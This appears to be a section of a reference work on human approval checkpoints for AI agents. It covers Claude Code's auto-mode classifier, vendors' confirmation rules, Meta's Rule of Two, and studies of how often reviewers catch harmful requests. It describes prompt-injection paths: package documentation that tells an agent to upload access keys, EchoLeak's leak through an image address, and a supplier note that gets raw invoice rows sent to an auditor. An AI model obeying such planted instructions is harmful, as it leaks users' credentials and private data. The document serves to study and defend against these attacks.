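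Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the documentation of a public code package, telling any agent that reads it to run a Python script that uploads the developer's access keys. An assessor working from the defaults of June 2026 would count one human checkpoint on this path, since Claude Code displays the command and waits for approval. The count is 0 for a developer with the Python rule and in any session that starts in bypass mode. The attacker doesn't need to know each developer's settings, because the same text reaches everyone who uses the package. If ten developers each open one session, and each session has the average 25% chance of starting in bypass mode, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

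The number of human checkpoints under default settings is probably the most a path will have, and an attacker can look for the lowest number. To get a true figure, a company has to check the settings its staff actually use and take the lowest count across all people and paths. Alternatively, it can lock the settings centrally.

A sandbox removes prompts with less risk than a standing permission. Anthropic has reported that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% (cited by Wang and colleagues). If the sandbox has no internet access and holds no access keys, the upload path is closed and there is nothing useful to ask the user about. This holds only if the sandbox's boundary is set correctly.

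### When approval stopped being the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would take over most of these decisions. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks tool calls in place of the user. People who had pinned a different mode kept it. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October it announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. At that point it still promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

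Anthropic's main argument is that the classifier stops far more dangerous commands than people do, a claim it tested with 1,053 paid testers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

In auto mode, Claude Code involves a person only after the classifier blocks an action. Claude may then ask the user about that action, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the classifier wrongly allows an injected command, nobody is asked to approve it, so the path count in auto mode is 0. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

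The switch to auto mode replaced a human checkpoint with an automated one for users who had been answering every prompt. Users with the Python rule had no checkpoint to lose. They gained an automated one, because auto mode suspends rules that broad and the classifier now checks commands that previously ran unseen. The path count is 0 for both groups.

These changes have made part of the April survey out of date. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and they cited this as a reason to keep people involved. Auto mode now makes that decision for most calls, after checking any narrower rules the user has set. Codex also has an automatic review mode. The survey's zero for intent anchoring is also doubtful, because auto mode checks whether actions fit the user's request.

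### What email, browser and workflow agents ask about

The office agents sold by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft still mostly leave decisions about consequential actions to a person, though each vendor has different rules for which actions require this.

OpenAI has separate rules for three products. For connected apps, such as an email account, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, including reading; read without asking but ask before making changes; read and take low-risk actions without asking; or take all supported actions without asking. People with personal accounts may also see an "Always allow" button on a request. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to members of company-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

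ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, separates permission to visit a site from permission to act there. By default, the user approves each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user can instead let ChatGPT judge each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under all three settings, ChatGPT is still meant to ask for confirmation before a payment or a booking.

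Workspace agents are OpenAI's closest product to the nightly filing job in the earlier example. Employees build them for colleagues, and they can run on a schedule or when another program triggers them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, actions that write to an app require approval by default, but the builder may be able to change this to "Never ask". A builder could therefore remove the checkpoint that protects a colleague's mail. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing the agent to email only addresses at the company's own domain, which blocks email to outside addresses whatever the approval setting.

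Google's wording is more tentative. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is "designed to ask" before certain actions, and *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says Gemini "aims to ask". The Chrome page also warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission. Neither page explains whether separate software enforces the rule. If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, an injected instruction could influence that decision too.

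Microsoft's general office agent, Copilot Cowork, shows a preview of the action and a button labeled with what it will do, such as "Send". Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists the actions that need approval or that users must complete themselves. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a feature planned for general release in September in Copilot Studio, its platform for building agents. If the maker of an agent turns on approval for a particular tool, calls to that tool pause regardless of the agent's instructions. This is more reliable than depending on the model to request approval, but it protects only the tools for which the maker has turned it on.

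The table compares the rules as the vendors documented them between July and November 2026, before any user has loosened them.

| Product | Sending | Buying | Deleting | Sharing | Not on the list for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected apps | Treated as higher risk: may be confirmed or denied | Same | Same | Same, for sharing settings and sensitive data | Reading, except at the strictest level |
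| ChatGPT cloud browser | If hard to reverse or a commitment | Confirm | If hard to reverse | Not listed separately | Reading, clicking and typing on approved sites |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Confirm | Not listed separately | Confirm | Not listed separately | Reading from apps |
| Gemini Spark | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm, as a change to the user's data | Confirm edits to shared files | Searching and summarising mail |
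| Gemini in Chrome | Confirm | User takes over | Confirm, as a change to the user's data | Confirm web forms | Adding items to a basket |
| Copilot Cowork | Confirm | Confirm or user takes over | Confirm; cannot delete in OneDrive or SharePoint | Confirm before personal details go to outside sites | Searching for and reading files |
| Copilot Studio | Only if the maker gates the tool | Same | Same | Same | Any tool the maker leaves ungated |

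Reading rarely needs approval, reasonably, because an assistant that asked before opening each email would be useless. The gap is in leaks that don't look like sending data. EchoLeak got data out through the address of an image, and no vendor lists loading a web address among its consequential actions. ChatGPT's cloud browser comes closest by asking about each new site. That puts one human checkpoint before a leak to an unfamiliar site, or zero if the user lets ChatGPT decide. Gemini in Chrome asks the user to approve a plan, but that approval doesn't count as a checkpoint because it comes before browsing starts.

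Scheduling removes more of the checkpoints in the table. Microsoft explains that Cowork may collect the approvals for a recurring task during setup so that the task can run unattended. An approval to send email then becomes a standing permission. Under the same stated rule, the path from an incoming message to an outgoing one has one human checkpoint when the user is present and none when the task runs unattended. Google warns that if a scheduled Spark task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. Copilot Studio is safer for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. These agents send review requests to a human supervisor, and the run stops if nobody answers in time.

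Cowork's preview documentation from April 2026 described two more shortcuts. "Don't ask again" approved similar actions for the rest of a conversation, and "Approve All" approved several waiting actions with one click. In the same version, Microsoft included a panel listing everything the user had approved with "Don't ask again". Wang and colleagues found no such view of a session's accumulated permissions in any of their 21 systems.

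Outdated documentation can also mislead an assessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* has a notice that the product is no longer available, but below it still describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

### Meta's rule for when a person must supervise

None of these lists tells a company whether its own agent needs a human checkpoint. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a published rule for deciding that. It names three properties:

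- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta took inspiration from a similar rule for the Chromium browser and from Willison's three ingredients of data theft. Its version covers more than theft, because a payment or a deleted file counts as a change of state even if no data leaves.

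The finance manager's email agent has all three properties because it reads mail from strangers, searches company files and sends messages. Meta analyzes a similar "Email-Bot" and offers three ways to make it comply with the rule.

Removing A means reading mail only from trusted senders. The finance manager would lose invoices from new suppliers, and a criminal who has taken over a known supplier's account would still get through. Removing B means running the agent without sensitive data, as in a test environment, but an email assistant can do little without that data. Restricting C is the practical choice. The agent may then send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The check raises the number of human checkpoints on the path that leaks the contract from 0 to 1, while a fixed list of recipients removes the path to an outside address.

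The list of trusted recipients doesn't stop every attack. In the invoice campaign that Trent described, the forwarding address looked like the company's own. If that address is genuine, any sensible list will include it. The agent would follow the rule, no one would check the message, and a colleague would receive a false invoice from a manager's account.

C can also be hard to recognise. EchoLeak worked because Microsoft 365 Copilot could communicate externally by displaying an image. A designer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have seen that it couldn't send email and classed it as AB and safe to run alone. Meta does anticipate this problem in another example, a travel assistant that must not visit web addresses it has constructed itself. That restriction would have blocked EchoLeak's image. The session limit also needs care when an agent has long-term memory, because a stranger's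 text can carry over into a session that otherwise appears to have only B and C.

The rule correctly requires supervision for the nightly job that forwards files, but nobody is there at that hour to provide it. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and hopes that other models will eventually supervise them. The rule already accepts any reliable validation, so a deployment can comply with no human checkpoints. It also doesn't distinguish between one approver and two, so the payment that two people must release satisfies it no better than the reply that one person sends. The rule specifies when someone or something must check, but not how good the check has to be. Meta itself notes that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

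## How often do people stop a harmful request?

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires showing people harmful requests and counting the refusals. The largest published test of this kind is in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study measured their answers to approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

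The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports these totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

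The 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is 11.6% to 15.8% (Wilson's method). The top of that range is far below the classifier's rate, so chance in who took part explains very little of the gap. The interval doesn't account for any difference in behavior between paid testers and people at work.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many real approvals probably come late in a long run of prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the study chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, part of the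 drop could come from differences between the groups.

Having only one dangerous command per tester also makes it impossible to tell whether some people are much better than others at catching them. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its rate by choosing its reviewers well. The drop over a session suggests that the second explanation is incomplete, because people who always read the prompt would refuse as often at the sixtieth prompt as at the sixth.

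### How far the 13.6% carries

Anthropic was replacing the approval prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people stop few harmful commands. It also didn't publish the commands used in the test, which matters more for the classifier's 89% than for the human rate. If the commands came from the kinds of harm already listed in the classifier's rules, the test was easy for the classifier.

The setting could have raised or lowered the human rate. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own files were at stake. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to take more care than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a competent attacker would try to use one that looks routine.

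The tasks were also coding tasks, and even a professional can find a shell command hard to read. The finance manager from the earlier example would see a recipient and a message in ordinary English, which might make a request easier to judge. But an email to a plausible address with the wrong file attached doesn't look dangerous, so this advantage is far from certain.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would also catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they refused dangerous commands four or five times as often as harmless ones, which would mean they could tell the two apart, but not well.

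The exact figure probably won't carry over to other settings. But working developers would catch at least half of such commands only if the artificial setting caused more than 40% of the testers' misses, which seems like a lot for commands that were meant to be obvious.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Approval rates are much easier to collect, because nobody has to plant a harmful request. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

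If most prompts are safe, the approval rate can't distinguish a perfect reviewer from a useless one. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are then harmful, and at an approval rate of 97% people refuse 3,000 requests in all. Two very different reviewers would produce that result:

| | Catches nothing | Catches everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
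| Harmless requests refused | 3,000 of 99,900 | 2,900 of 99,900 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 0 | 1 |

The general relation is:

refusal rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f

Here *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that people refuse. When *h* is 0.001, raising *c* from 0 to 1 increases the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A slight change in *f* would hide that increase.

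The approval rate becomes informative when harmful requests are common. People can't refuse more harmful requests than they refuse in total, so *c* can't exceed the refusal rate divided by *h*. If a tenth of all requests were harmful, a refusal rate of 3% would cap the catch rate at 30%. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the same refusal rate would be compatible with any catch rate.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. The share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half. Users may have been reading less, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

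Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful requests either. A user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

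A company also can't find its catch rate by asking its staff. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from agents. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Anthropic's testers were different people, but if nearly half of them had read their prompts carefully, more should have refused a clearly dangerous command than the 13.6% who did.

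### Higher catch rates on everyday tasks

People did far better in a simulation of ordinary errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's instructions required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

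Thirty-four participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 142 of 238 overreach requests (about 60%) and approved 94% of the required actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Refusal rates varied a good deal by action. About 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and roughly two thirds refused each of five other actions, but only 12% refused a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight.

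Many people would welcome that phone call, which is a reason for caution about the 60%. No attacker was behind any of the seven actions, and some of the approvals Yan counts as failures may have come from people who wanted a $12 travel insurance policy.

Yan also tried two ways of asking less often, and neither improved protection. In one, a model allowed eight of the required actions without asking and sent the remaining ten actions, including all the overreach, to the participant. Participants refused 54% of the overreach. In the other, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. Their rules and refusals together stopped about 40% of the overreach.

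The main reason is that these participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them for approval, and they approved two thirds of what they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24 of them. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

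*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a case closer to the attacks this reference covers. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, and the request is harmful only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

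Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six harmless and six malicious. The requests came from three areas of work: email and calendar, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen displayed | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
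| The exact tool call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would bring about | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The last screen uses only facts from the log. It puts the user's restriction at the top, then states the combined effect in a sentence or two, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this arrangement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may not have helped. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people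 approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

With the better screens, people took about twice as long as with the plain prompt, reported a heavier workload and refused more harmless requests. A finance manager who handles five requests a day could easily spare half a minute for each, but a developer who sees two hundred would lose nearly two hours.

Harmful requests were also unusually common in both studies. They made up 7 of 18 requests for Yan's participants and half of all requests for Hossain's volunteers, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a session that could run past fifty prompts. Anthropic's testers also had the lowest catch rate, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity alone. Still, Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the dominant risk when violations are rare, and attacks will probably be rarer in a real deployment than in any of these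 studies.

### Watching an agent use a browser

Browser and computer-use agents click and type on a screen as a person would. A human supervisor often watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong, so the supervisor has to notice the problem without being prompted.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, tested this with manipulative web pages. The study built its tasks around 16 dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. Participants could let the recording run, which signalled approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was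 doing. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, the traps were avoided 72% of the time when people worked alone and 85% of the time when they supervised Operator. The avoidance rate rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. The largest gain was for bad default settings, from 33% to 80%. The rate for forced registration, where a site requires an account for no good reason, fell from 40% to 25%. Each of these percentages is based on about eleven people, so the smaller differences mean little.

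The 85% can't serve as a catch rate, because it combines the agent's behaviour with the person's. Operator was the most robust of six agents that Tang and colleagues had tested, and it avoided some traps without help. Participants also tended to stop a task when the agent did anything unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, which avoided the trap whether or not they had seen it. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent picked. But participants almost always examined the action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it.

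Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising an agent on the live web with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not comparably improve people's ability to stop a problematic action once it was visible. Most of the benefit of a plan came from preventing problematic actions, so a company shouldn't expect people who approve plans to become better at catching later problems.

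People also miss mistakes when they inspect the agent's work afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that displays its plan, every action and a series of screenshots. The first group were employees of a large technology company who already knew agents well. They could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. Even so, person and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong:

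- **Adding a pizza to a shopping cart:** one of nine attempts.
- **Collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site:** five of ten.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes:** ten of twelve.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy barely changed, although a study of only 12 people could have missed a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A company that measured only review time would have judged the new display a success.

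*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice visible failures and silent defects in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes code with a defect that passed every check. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. An injected instruction is more like a silent defect, since an attacker gains nothing from an error message. EchoLeak's email, for example, told Copilot not to mention the email.

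### The missing study of email agents

No published study appears to measure how often people refuse an injected request from an email agent. Hossain and colleagues included email among their three areas but did not report its results separately. Yan's assistant handled an inbox, but the inbox contained no messages from an attacker.

The closest evidence is on whether people notice an attack when they aren't asked to approve the agent's actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people to complete realistic tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios. In the email scenario, participants had to review and answer messages in a simulated mailbox, and a malicious email caused the agent to reply with private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed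 unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI. Across all nine scenarios, 8.6% noticed something when the only protection was a notice at the start. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. For the email agent, the rate was 9.3% with the opening notice and 15% with the interrupting alert. Alerts helped much more where people could check the result at a glance, as with an agent that answered questions from web searches, where the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%.

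The comparison between warnings is unreliable. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their method but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. If the results are correct, only about 20 people saw the email scenario with alerts, and 15% of them is three people. The low rate with the opening notice comes from a larger group, but it isn't a catch rate, because the agent never asked permission to send the reply. Many more of them might have refused if a prompt had shown them the private information and the recipient.

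None of these figures therefore applies directly to the finance manager's company. The closest stop rates range from about 5%, for a tester who has already answered fifty prompts, to about 76%, for a volunteer who has a carefully designed screen and sees an attack in every second request. If the manager's agent asks about every message it sends and shows only a short description, her situation is closer to the tester's.

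## Why do people approve what they should refuse?

Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so a long run of prompts explains only part of their misses. The misses have four likely causes, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Cause | When people should miss most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: attention falls as the same kind of prompt keeps coming | Late in a run of similar prompts | Fewer prompts, a break, or a prompt that looks new |
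| Rarity: people miss what they seldom meet | When almost every request is harmless | Meeting harmful requests more often |
| Automation bias: people accept the system's proposal in place of their own checking | When the agent has already proposed an answer | Deciding before seeing the proposal |
| Lack of knowledge: the person can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one | From the first prompt onwards | Better information or a more expert reviewer |

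Most of the evidence comes from browser warnings and cancer screening, which researchers have studied for much longer than agents.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting.

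The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

The experiment separates habituation from two of the other causes fairly well. More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so warnings that students should refuse weren't rare, and the students had shown in the quiz that they knew which ones to refuse. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, but both groups had the chance to learn that, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them.

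Vance and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the refusals. For the unchanging design, leaving out the effect of breaks, it gives:

log-odds of refusing = 2.08 − 0.027 × (number of warnings seen so far)

Each further warning cuts the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, so after 77 warnings a person is as likely to refuse as not. The students took about three weeks to see that many. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day would reach that point in less than half a workday if refusals declined at the same rate per prompt, though the study didn't test a pace close to that.

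A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing the next risky app, but the effect was barely statistically significant. In a companion experiment, volunteers in a brain scanner saw 260 warnings a day for five days. Their attention declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. An earlier scanning study, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues' *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning.

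People who have stopped looking at prompts can miss a change in the text. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An approver faces the same kind of change when a malicious tool call appears in a run of harmless ones.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A finance manager who spends her day dismissing calendar reminders may therefore be partly habituated before her agent asks her to approve anything. The effect was smaller when security warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different kind of response.

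Habituation therefore calls for fewer prompts. A changing design helps too, but refusals still fell by 11 points in three weeks with one.

### Do people click through nine in ten browser warnings?

Wang and colleagues compare approval fatigue to browser security, where they say users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. A browser shows an SSL warning when it can't verify a website's identity. Their source for this figure is an interview study of security analysts and their alarms, so it isn't evidence about browser users.

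The field data are quite different. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows the share that people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

All six rates are below 90%, and for five of them most people turned back. The figures are old and cover only people who had agreed to share usage data. The Firefox SSL figure comes from a much smaller sample of people using a pre-release version. Wang and colleagues point out that later redesigns of SSL warnings greatly improved compliance.

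A 2009 laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review found click-through rates of 90% and above for warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. When other researchers repeated the study with a more representative group, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have felt the same, so 13.6% may be somewhat low for people at work.

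People seem to respond to how often a warning is correct. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, whereas many SSL warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites. In Chrome, the most common SSL error was a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust. People clicked through 81.8% of those warnings, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and decided faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue, but people could also have learned that this error is usually harmless.

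Part of the gap between the browsers may arise because Firefox by default remembered a site the user had accepted, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back at one site's warning but proceeds to another site nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. The approval rate for an agent's actions also depends on whether the product remembers the user's answers.

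Approval prompts are more like Chrome's SSL warning than Firefox's malware warning. A browser shows a malware warning only when it has evidence against a site, and the user can usually go to another site. An agent set to confirm every message asks for approval even when nothing looks wrong, and refusing delays work that the user requested. People who heed malware warnings may well approve an agent's requests without scrutiny.

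Adding a second confirmation probably won't fix that. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary. This supports counting an "Are you sure?" prompt in the path count as part of the decision it asks people to confirm.

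### Attacks are rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

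Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases they read in that period contained cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms, half with cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily work.

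Lack of skill can't explain those seven misses. The comparison has a flaw, because the second reading was in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful than they were with patients who seemed real.

When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Habituation depends instead on how many prompts a person has seen. Even a reviewer who isn't habituated could miss an attack because she has never seen one.

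Attacks on an agent are probably much rarer than the targets in these studies. Suppose the finance manager approves 20 messages a day, or about 5,000 a year, and one of those 5,000 is an attack. Attacks then make up 0.02% of the messages, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in the 2005 experiment. If her company adds a filter that removes nine attacks in ten, she sees about one attack every ten years. She is much safer overall, but she is also less likely to catch the attack that gets through.

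Any one form of attack is rarer than attacks overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A manager who is good at spotting false invoices may still miss an attacker's first request to send out a contract.

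These tasks are mostly picture searches, whereas an approval request is a few lines of text, so the size of the effect could well be different. The direction is probably the same, because researchers have found the effect in tasks as varied as searching for letters and noticing hazards while driving.

Approving by default can also be a reasonable bet. If a prompt gives the manager no clue either way, refusing is worthwhile only when

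h × L > (1 − h) × C

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *L* is the loss from a successful attack and *C* is the cost of refusing a harmless request. If *h* is 1 in 5,000 and each needless refusal costs $5 of working time, the loss has to exceed about $25,000. The manager also feels the $5 every time, while her company bears most of the loss.

### Planting test requests

The effect of rarity on detection has proved hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

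*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from scattering the test cases through the work. Students searched for a T among Ls, and one real display in ten contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed 50 test displays, all containing a T, into 250 real ones and gave feedback after each test. The students found more of the real Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms.

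But the tests have to resemble the real cases people need to catch. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. A company that plants only false invoices may therefore do little to help its staff notice a leaked contract.

Airports already use this method, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The evidence that planted cases improve real detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

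The company could change the text of an approval prompt on the screen and leave the real tool call alone, as Anthropic did, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. But it would need many tests. To make harmful requests 1% of what the finance manager sees, it would have to plant about one a week, and people in the 2005 experiment still missed 30% of targets when they were that rare. To raise the share to 10%, it would have to plant more than two every working day.

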